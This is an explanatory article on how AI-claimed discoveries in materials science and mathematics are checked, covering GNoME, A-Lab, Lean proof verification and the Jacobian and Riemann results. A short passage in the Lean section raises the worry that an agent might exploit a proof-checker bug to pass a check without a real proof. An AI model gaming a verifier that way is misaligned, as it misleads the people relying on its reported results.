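# Verifying scientific discoveries claimed by AI systems before they are trusted

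## What an AI system's discovery claim asserts

A discovery claim asserts that something is real, that nobody knew of it before, and that the claim describes it correctly. In 2009, a robot called Adam became the first machine to find new scientific knowledge by itself, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research. AI systems have since proposed crystals, proteins, proofs and computer programs. They generate hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them, and *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that without reliable checking the surplus could hold science back.

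### Where the claims come from

Some claims come from a model that only predicts, so the claimed material may never have been made. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, proposes inorganic crystals and uses computed energies to estimate whether each would be stable or break down into other compounds. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million structures and listed almost 400,000 of them as stable, according to *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024).

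In a self-driving laboratory, robots make and measure samples, and software uses the results to choose the next experiment. At A-Lab, in Berkeley, robots mix and heat powders and then take an X-ray pattern of the product. An algorithm analyses the pattern, decides whether the synthesis worked, and changes the recipe if it did not. The A-Lab team reported making 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reject that count in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. Such a claim depends on both a real sample and the software that interprets it.

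An AI research agent uses a language model to choose and carry out research steps itself, such as searching the literature, writing and running analysis code, and drafting the paper. Ding and colleagues count a system as an agent if it handles at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage, which excludes a chatbot answering a scientist's single question. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a recent discovery claim involving such agents. Agents running on Claude, the company's language model, searched DNA data and picked out an enzyme with an unusual pattern of repeats around it, which resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic did not yet know what the enzyme system does.

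These sources often feed one another. A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, so an error in a calculation could carry over into the laboratory's list of materials to make.

### The parts of a claim

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that a discovery requires recognising both that something exists and what it is. Schindler's *Scientific Discovery* defends this view with cases in which the two recognitions came years apart. In 1958 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff detected bands of stronger and weaker magnetism on the floor of the eastern Pacific. They singled out only the stronger bands as striking and had no workable explanation for them. The explanation, that new sea floor records each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as it forms, came in 1963. With the Higgs boson, the description came first, in the 1960s, and physicists did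 not observe the particle until 2012.

AI systems produce claims of both sorts, and a different part of the discovery is missing in each. GNoME supplies a full description of a crystal that nobody has seen, while Anthropic's agents supplied an observation that still lacks an explanation.

A discoverer can describe something correctly enough without understanding it perfectly. Schindler points out that J. J. Thomson, whom physicists generally credit with discovering the electron in 1897, did not know that electrons behave like waves. For a crystal, the working standard is fairly clear. The description should correctly state which elements the crystal contains, in what proportions, and how its atoms are arranged.

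Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, ask for more than existence and description. They want a predicted material to be credible, meaning that a laboratory could make it, to be more than a trivial extension of known compounds, and to show some evidence of use. Combining their test with Kuhn's, and separating a measured property from its practical value, gives five parts:

- the thing exists;
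- it is what the claim describes;
- it is new;
- it has the stated property;
- it matters.

Who deserves credit for a claimed discovery, such as a crystal, is a separate question from whether it is real. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that an AI system can be a discoverer even if it lacks human-like understanding.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

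Most disputes over AI-proposed materials concern the second part of the claim, and two common salts can show why. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride crystallise in the same arrangement, with chloride ions on one set of equivalent positions, called a site, and metal ions on another. If someone grinds the two salts together, the powder contains two phases, or distinct crystalline substances, because every grain is still one salt or the other.

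The two metals can also share a crystal. In a solid solution, written Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, sodium and potassium ions occupy the metal sites at random, and x, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the chance that a given site holds potassium. This powder has a single phase with a disordered structure. In an ordered structure, each kind of atom has its own sites. For example, sodium and potassium might fill alternate layers. The smallest repeating block of the crystal then usually becomes larger or less symmetrical, because the sodium and potassium layers are not equivalent.

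Powder X-ray diffraction (XRD) can often tell these cases apart. The instrument directs X-rays at a powder and records the angles at which they come off strongly, and the resulting peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms. Ground-up grains of the two salts give two sets of peaks. A solid solution gives one set, in between. Its position follows roughly from a rule known as Vegard's law, by which the edge of the repeating block changes in proportion to composition:

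a(x) ≈ (1 − x) · a(NaCl) + x · a(KCl)

The edge of the crystal's repeating block is about 5.64 ångströms long for sodium chloride and 6.29 for potassium chloride (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so an even mixture should have an edge near 5.97. An ordered crystal may show extra peaks, or peaks of different strength, because its repeating block is larger.

Those differences can be too faint to see. X-rays scatter from electrons, and Leeman and colleagues note that when two ions have similar numbers of electrons, XRD may not reveal whether they are ordered. Sodium and potassium ions are easier to distinguish because they have 10 and 18 electrons, but those of terbium and dysprosium, neighbours in the periodic table, differ by only one. Chemical analysis does not solve this problem. An even mixture of grains, an even solid solution and an ordered crystal of the same composition all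 contain the same elements in the same ratio, and most methods of analysis average over a large part of the sample.

Suppose a model predicts NaKCl₂, a compound invented for this example, with sodium and potassium in alternate layers. A robotic laboratory reports having made it, and an agent writes a paper that also claims sodium ions move through it fast enough for use in a battery.

The compound may not exist, and the furnace may have yielded only grains of the two starting salts. If the product is a single phase, its metals may be randomly arranged, in which case the laboratory has made an ordinary solid solution and described it wrongly. If the layers are real, a chemist may have published them decades ago in a journal that the database does not cover. Even if they are new, the electrical measurement may have picked up current carried by moisture on the grains. And if the ions do move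 quickly, a cheaper solid may already do the job better, so battery makers would have no reason to use the new one.

A discovery claim can also be partly true and partly false. The powder would conduct just as well if its structure were disordered, so a correct measurement of conductivity doesn't support the claim about layers. A laboratory that tried to improve the material by adjusting those layers would be trying to change a structure the material doesn't have.

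The argument over Anthropic's enzyme followed the same divisions. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Few critics seem to have doubted that the pattern exists. One biologist disputed its importance in a widely shared post, arguing that spotting odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part and working out their function is the hard part. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputed its novelty, saying that his team had already found the pattern. Evidence about the pattern's importance would not settle whether it was new, or vice versa. The news summary *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre also wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his chats with Claude,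 which Anthropic denies.

### Reproduction, replication and independent checks

Reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data, code or sample. Replication means getting the same result from a new experiment, normally by other people. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines the terms in nearly the same way, but it limits reproducibility to computation and counts a repeat by the original team as replication. Other fields have used the words the other way round. In computer science, the Association for Computing Machinery adopted badges for papers in 2016 that used "replicability" to mean reusing the authors' own materials. Readers who see the word "replicated" therefore have to check which of the two took place.

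For NaKCl₂, a reproduction would mean rerunning the analysis software on the original X-ray pattern or putting the original powder back in the instrument, while a replication would start from fresh salts. A reproduction can expose a coding error or a result that depended on an unrecorded setting, but not a wrong assumption, because the rerun relies on the same assumption. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target, where arrows can land close together but far from the centre.

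An independent check is a test whose errors do not share a cause with the errors of the system that made the claim. This independence matters more than the number of tests. If a program wrongly accepts one false compound in ten, adding a second test with the same error rate but unrelated causes of error would reduce that to one in a hundred. Running the same program on a similar sample would still let through nearly one in ten, and repeating this in a third or fourth laboratory would hardly help. A replication is therefore not always an independent check. Measuring the original powder with a different technique may provide one without a replication.

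Agreement among language models is weak evidence that a claim is correct. Ding and colleagues observe that models in a group share training data and blind spots, so they can become more confident without becoming more accurate. They also cite work showing that models used as judges give higher marks to familiar text, regardless of its quality. An agent therefore gains little by having a copy of itself review its paper.

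### How firmly evidence settles a claim

Ding and colleagues arrange checks on a ladder of eight rungs, based on whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. The five rungs below, ordered from firmest to weakest, cover most of what someone checking discoveries will encounter.

| Evidence | Example | What can still be wrong after a pass |
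|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program accepts every step of a theorem | The formal statement may not match the question that people meant to ask |
| Executable test | A fitted equation predicts data held back from the fitting | Other equations may fit equally well, and untested cases may differ |
| Physical measurement | An instrument records the X-ray pattern of a powder | The interpretation of the reading |
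| Expert judgement | A chemist reviews the evidence and accepts it | The expert may lack information or follow the system's framing |
| A model's own opinion | A language model scores its own result | Almost anything |

Of the remaining rungs, citation of sources and scoring by trained models fall between measurement and expert judgement, and agreement among agents is just above a model's own opinion. Ding and colleagues place simulation on the same rung as physical measurement, which is generous for claims about new matter because a simulation can use the same approximations as the model that made the prediction.

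The gap between the bottom of the table and the middle is large in practice. The paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed results when it acted as its own evaluator. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical campaign. This is a strong result, but 65–78% of the designs still failed when measured.

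Ding and colleagues wrote mainly about computing research, where a test program can settle many questions, so the ladder needs some care in other fields. No proof or test program can establish that a crystal exists, so measurement is the strongest evidence available for that part of a claim. Expert judgement ranks low because an agent's presentation can sway the expert. This is a fair worry about a reviewer who sees only a finished paper, but it applies less to a crystallographer who goes back to the raw X-ray pattern and tries other explanations.

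Ding and colleagues also insist that the rungs apply to single assertions, not to whole systems. A telescope agent's decision about where to point gets a physical test, while its interpretation of the light may get none. The assertions in the NaKCl₂ paper would be just as unevenly supported. The peaks are a measurement, the alternate layers are an interpretation of the peaks, and the usefulness in batteries is so far an opinion. Readers may wrongly extend their trust in the measurement to the other two.

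### The order of checks

The parts of a discovery claim depend on one another, so it makes sense to check them in order, starting with whatever directly supports the claim. For a proof or a program, that means running a proof checker or a test. For a crystal that has only been predicted, it means asking whether the structure is chemically plausible before anyone tries to make it. For a powder from a robotic laboratory, it means working out which phases the powder contains. The next steps are to search for earlier reports, have other laboratories repeat the work, and finally decide whether to rely on the result.

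Judging whether a material is new means comparing it with everything already known, which requires a correct description of it. It therefore makes sense to confirm the structure before searching for earlier reports, even though a database query takes seconds and an X-ray analysis may take days. A mistaken structure is especially likely to look new, because nobody has had reason to record it. Someone who looks up layered NaKCl₂ will find nothing if no such crystal has ever existed, and may take the empty result as proof of a discovery when the powder is a solid solution that chemists have known for generations.

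Leeman and colleagues therefore ask the checker to try to prove the claim wrong. The checker lists every known substance that the ingredients could plausibly have formed, including leftover starting materials and contaminants, and tests whether any of them, alone or mixed, accounts for the evidence. If the new material differs from a known one only in how its atoms are ordered, the claimant has to demonstrate that ordering. If known substances explain the evidence adequately, there is no new material to check for novelty.

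## Checking proofs, counterexamples and programs

An answer in mathematics can take decades to find and minutes to check, so the easiest claims to test are mathematical. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual social media post that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

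### A counterexample that anyone can check

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant is computed from its rates of change. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that different inputs close together give different outputs. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. A map with such a determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output refutes the conjecture.

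The mathematician Terence Tao sets out Alpöge's example on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map turns (x, y, z) into (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two calculations. One finds the determinant, which combines the nine rates at which A, B and C change with x, y and z. The determinant equals −2 at every point because all the other terms cancel. At points of the form (1, 0, z), for example, it is (−18z² + 18z) + (18z² − 18z − 2) = −2.

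The other calculation evaluates the map at three points: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. A is then −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4, while B and C are zero. The other two points also give (−1/4, 0, 0). A map that sends three inputs to one output has no inverse, so the conjecture is false.

Finding the map was far harder than checking it. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree 18. About 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. He also explains why the example works, although a checker doesn't need to know this. The map is a disguised way of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and a typical cubic splits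 into such a pair in three ways.

Others soon confirmed the result with different tools. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) uses the proof checker Isabelle, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* (Quantum Calculus) gives a few lines of code for the algebra program Mathematica. These checks are independent, because pencil and paper, Isabelle and Mathematica are unlikely to share a mistake. The result covers three dimensions and above, but the two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

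### Long proofs need readers

Few results can be checked with a short calculation. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Who verifies the verifier?* reports that nine experts, including a Fields Medalist, read the hundred-page argument over a weekend and put their names to it. The essay points out that AI systems can produce ever more plausible proofs, while the time experts have to check them is fixed.

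Checking a proof by reading it is slow because ordinary proofs leave out steps that the reader has to supply, and one wrong sign can invalidate everything after it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review.

AI models can speed up the search for errors. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). But a model's failure to find an error in a long proof is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

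### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics to build on.

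Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The proof takes two even numbers, a + a and b + b, and uses a + b as the k for their sum. It then has to show that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b), using rules of addition that Lean has already accepted. A small component of Lean called the kernel checks the steps of the finished proof, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

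The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) therefore recommends exporting a proof and running it through several checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. In 2026, as AI models became very good at finding bugs, there was a short spike in the number discovered in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He responded by creating con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness.

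People still have to read the statement to check that it says what was intended. If the author had mistakenly defined "even" as n = k for some k, every number would be even. Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that nothing flags this kind of error, which leaves a theorem that is true but about the wrong thing.

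People also have to look for gaps and added assumptions. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and any result that relies on that step is also incomplete. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Members of the Lean community (2025) noticed that some published AI proofs were incomplete. The developers' own checking setup had apparently accepted them, while another server caught them. Passing the check also doesn't show that a theorem is new, because Lean does not search the literature.

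### The October release and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, mostly produced by an unreleased model. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

Buzzard proposes four tests for AI-written Lean code. The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean, and the code must compile, prove that statement, and not rely on a bug in Lean. In November he wrote that many of the October results had not yet been systematically put through these tests.

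Buzzard, quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the headline result.

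The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked much more thoroughly. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Alpöge, working with Claude, released his proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than nine experts could read in a weekend.

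A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's tests:

- **Statement.** Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording. Alpöge therefore could not have phrased it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file of raw proof steps.
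- **Match.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same.
- **Validity.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. They worked on an inert file, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have affected them.

The main theorems also rest on only three core axioms and contain no "sorry", according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Huxiu adds that Claude wrote the kernel of con-leche, one of the checkers. Claude also worked on the proof, but this matters little for independence because con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and checkers from other people gave the same verdict.

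The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, although mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute will pay its $1 million prize only after a solution has been published and publicly scrutinised for at least two years. The code's other four main theorems cover a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, and reports that a "generalised" Riemann hypothesis has been proved are correct only for that family.

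### The dispute over OpenAI's results

Much of the criticism of OpenAI concerns credit and understanding. On 8 September 2026 the company announced that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had published progress on related problems about 12 hours earlier. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of stepping up its effort after hearing of their work. He had used the company's coding tool on unpublished drafts and suspected that the drafts had reached its model, according to China Newsweek's *你想毁掉自己的职业生涯吗？* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations.

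OpenAI published that proof with a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that this lets anyone check the mathematics without taking the company's word for it. The published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested, and OpenAI said it would not claim the Clay prize for it. The Lean code cannot settle the dispute with Buckmaster, because a valid proof doesn't show where its ideas came from.

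Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration complaining of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). They argued that companies harm mathematics by using open problems as benchmarks, because its main aim is conceptual understanding.

The October release intensified the dispute. OpenAI says it wanted to enable further progress in mathematics and drew on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, had already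 warned in a Leiden University (2026) article that inaccurate AI drafts are easy to produce and that their errors are likely to spread as others build on them.

Each side has a good case about correctness, but for different papers. Where Lean code proves the main theorem, readers can rely on the result however badly the paper is written. But more than half of the papers came without any Lean code, and for those OpenAI left the laborious work of checking the proofs to readers. Formalising everything in a hurry would also be risky. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but expect a careless one to do lasting damage.

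### Proofs about programs

People usually check a program by running it on chosen inputs, which leaves all others untested. A formal proof can cover every input, within the limits of its statement. According to Huxiu, engineers have used Lean to verify Rust code and Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Such work has traditionally been slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

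Suppose a proof shows that a program for opening image files cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to one megabyte. The proof doesn't cover larger files or show that the program displays the right picture. Someone who called the program "proved secure" would be claiming much more than the computer checked.

### Why laboratory claims cost more to check

A proof or a program is a text, so anyone who downloads it has all of it. A new powder may exist in only one laboratory, and the written recipe may omit whatever made it work, such as a trace of moisture. The rules for a valid proof are also fixed in advance, and applying them gives the same result every time. The Jacobian determinant is −2 on every computer, whereas two X-ray instruments will record slightly different patterns from the same powder, and someone still has to decide which crystals produced them.

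When checking takes little effort, an AI system can also test its own guesses as it searches. Ding and colleagues describe FunSearch, which runs every program its language model proposes and scores the output, and AlphaTensor, which accepts a new method of multiplying matrices only if the algebra is valid. A robotic laboratory can search in the same way, but if its software misinterprets the measurements, it will use wrong results to choose each new experiment.

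*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for research run by AI and robots, reports that among the best-funded recent efforts, only those done entirely on computers complete the whole research cycle without human help. For a crystal that nobody has made, the nearest equivalent to a machine-checkable proof in Lean is a computed energy. Anyone with the software can recompute it, but the result will contain the same approximations.

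## Checking a predicted material that nobody has made

A crystal prediction consists of a chemical formula, a list of atomic positions and a computed energy. The energy usually comes from density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for approximating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. Tracking how every electron affects every other is impractical for a real solid, so DFT works with the overall density of the electrons. It uses an approximate formula, called a functional, for the part of the energy that nobody can compute exactly. Different functionals give slightly different energies.

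A low energy doesn't make a crystal stable. What matters is whether the same atoms could reach a lower energy by forming something else.

### The convex hull

Suppose two hypothetical elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. Chemists measure a compound's energy relative to its pure elements, and AB's is −400 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. On a graph of energy against the share of B, straight lines run from A down to AB and back up to B. These lines are the convex hull, the set of lowest-energy combinations of phases. Each point on a line represents a mixture of the two substances at the line's ends, so a compound above the line could release energy by decomposing into the mixture directly below it.

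A model now proposes A₃B at −230 and A₂B at −275. A₃B lies halfway between A and AB, where the hull is at −200, so it is 30 meV per atom below the hull. It looks stable and becomes a new corner of the hull. A₂B also looks stable at first, because the old hull at its composition is at −267. But two units of A₂B contain the same atoms as one of A₃B and one of AB, and that mixture has a lower energy:

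energy above hull = −275 − [⅔ × (−230) + ⅓ × (−400)] ≈ +12 meV per atom

A₂B is therefore below the old hull but above the updated one, and should decompose.

### How GNoME made its list

GNoME's two counts differ for the same reason. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that 2.2 million structures fall below the earlier hull, and that 381,000 of these lie on the updated hull.

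The Google DeepMind team began with about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project. Software swapped some or all of the elements in known crystals for others, which yielded more than a billion candidates. A separate search started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

The candidates were filtered by a graph neural network, which treats a crystal as a network of atoms linked to their neighbours and passes information along the links to estimate the crystal's total energy. The team ran DFT on the most promising candidates, added the results to the training data and repeated the cycle six times. The share of tested structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. For the search that began with formulas, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

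DFT calculations can reveal the network's mistakes but not errors in DFT itself. The team therefore recalculated some of the crystals with a more accurate functional, and 84% of those with two or three elements remained stable. The other 16% failed even though the check was only partly independent, since both calculations use DFT.

The best evidence came from other laboratories. The team found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched entries that other researchers had independently added to the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of structures determined by experiment. The company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), says these matches show that the predictions "accurately reflect reality". The matches do show that GNoME can find real crystals, but they don't give a success rate. Nobody had tried to make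 most of the other structures, so a list with many false entries could contain the same 736 matches.

### Why small errors matter near the hull

If the computed energy of A₃B were 40 meV per atom too low, its true energy would be −190 meV per atom and it would lie above the original hull. Many candidates are this close to the hull, so a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about which materials are stable.

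*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) used the Matbench Discovery benchmark to measure how well models predict which crystals are stable. Models trained on the Materials Project judged about 215,000 other crystals. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations rated 33,000 of these as stable, so a crystal picked at random would have had about a 15% chance of being rated stable.

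| Model | Average error (meV per atom) | Share of its "stable" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-MP | 33 | 80% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 57 | 58% |
| CHGNet | 63 | 51% |
| CGCNN+P | 113 | 39% |
| CGCNN | 138 | 44% |

CGCNN+P estimates energies more accurately than CGCNN but is worse at identifying stable crystals. More of its predictions fall near the convex hull, the energy threshold for stability, where a small error can change whether a crystal is classified as stable. The models also tend to misclassify unstable crystals as stable. Riebesell and colleagues suspect this is because stable crystals are overrepresented in the training data.

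A checker can avoid many of these errors by choosing candidates far below the hull. Among the 10,000 crystals that one leading model, EquiformerV2 + DeNS, ranked as most stable, about 97% were stable according to DFT, compared with 77% of all those it predicted to be stable.

Models have improved since then. The benchmark's F1 score combines the share of "stable" predictions that are correct with the share of stable crystals that the model identifies. The best score in the 2025 paper was 0.831, and *ILMlip* (2026) reports 0.935 for the current leader. But the benchmark treats DFT results as correct, so a perfect score would show only that a model reproduced those results, including the wrong ones.

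DFT databases sometimes disagree. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 compounds that appear in more than one of three large databases. Fourteen were below the hull in one database and above it in another. For two of the compounds, the databases differed by about 100 meV per atom.

### The critique of GNoME

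Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, a public selection of the predictions, and then drew 10 at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures. They looked for compounds that were credible, novel and useful, and found little evidence of any that met all three criteria.

They doubt the predictions mainly because some give similar metals an ordered arrangement. In the predicted crystal TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium occupy separate sites, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. In a real sample, the two would almost certainly mix at random, making the material a variant of the known compound La₂SeO₂. Another predicted compound, TbSmF₃₀, has far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and its predicted structure contains loose fluorine molecules.

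The symmetry of GNoME's whole list supports this objection, since ordering usually lowers a crystal's symmetry. The list's four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and together cover about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it covers 1% of structures.

Many entries are also unlikely to be useful. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these two groups make up about 11% of the list.

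As for novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri matched all ten of their random picks to known structures in the ICSD. Ten is a small sample, but if only 70% of the list had such matches, ten out of ten would happen less than 3% of the time. The first 250 entries contain examples of the problems, but they were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. Cheetham and Seshadri also found GNoME's overall compositions credible and thought the underlying approach was sound.

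In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind stood by all the paper's claims and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that other scientists had independently made. It added that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. The second point reasonably answers part of the complaint about novelty, because changing a known crystal's composition is an established way to improve its properties. It doesn't answer the objection about ordering, because the crystal that GNoME described doesn't form if the metals mix. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that some predictions, such as H₂O₁₁, would look wrong even to most high school students, which suggested to him that nobody had done basic quality control.

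The two sides also use the word "discovery" differently. *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age* (Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for materials that someone has made and calls computed ones candidates. The GNoME paper's conclusion is fairly close to this view, listing disorder, atomic vibrations, competing structures and synthesis as open problems. But the company's announcement presented all 2.2 million crystals as discoveries.

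### What stability at absolute zero leaves out

The hull is based on the energies of perfect crystals at absolute zero, while chemists often make materials at around 1,000 °C. Some materials above the hull exist anyway. Diamond, for example, has a slightly higher energy than graphite, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange.

Disorder makes a crystal more stable at high temperatures. If two elements share a set of sites at random in equal amounts, the crystal's free energy falls by kT ln 2 per site, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. Two of every five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are metals, so mixing them lowers the free energy by about 30 meV per atom. That probably outweighs any energy saved by keeping two such similar ions on separate sites.

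In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) estimated how many of GNoME's predicted materials are likely to be disordered, meaning that different elements would share sites in the crystal. They trained a neural network on 118,684 crystals from the ICSD to predict disorder from a formula alone, and it was right for 90% of the compounds held back for testing. It classed 80–84% of GNoME's predictions as likely to be disordered, compared with 39–47% of the Materials Project's entries that have no match in the ICSD.

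The exact figure is uncertain because GNoME's formulas are unlike most of those in the training data. It could also be too low, since the network doesn't account for crystals in which some sites are partly empty. But other evidence also suggests that the problem is widespread. The network classified nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random picks as disordered, and *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that many GNoME structures have plausible disordered parents in the ICSD. Predicting an ordered version of a disordered material can still be useful, because it gives a rough idea of the material's properties.

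A computed structure can be unstable even when the forces on every atom cancel, because the slightest push would send the atoms into a different arrangement. Calculating the crystal's vibrations reveals this instability, because some of the frequencies come out as imaginary numbers.

*Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) warns that a candidate can look stable simply because researchers have barely explored its combination of elements. For example, A₂B may look stable until someone computes the competing compound A₃B. The paper therefore scores candidates partly on how thoroughly others have searched the same chemical system.

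**Competing reactions.** A stable compound may still be hard to make if its ingredients tend to form something else. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) compares two known oxides, LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃, which lie 31 and 33 meV per atom above the hull. When lanthanum oxide reacts with niobium oxide, forming LaNbO₄ releases much more energy than forming LaNb₃O₉. The competing reactions in the recipe for LaGaO₃ are weaker.

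The team scores a recipe with a weighted sum, in which lower is better:

Γ = w₀ΔG + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂

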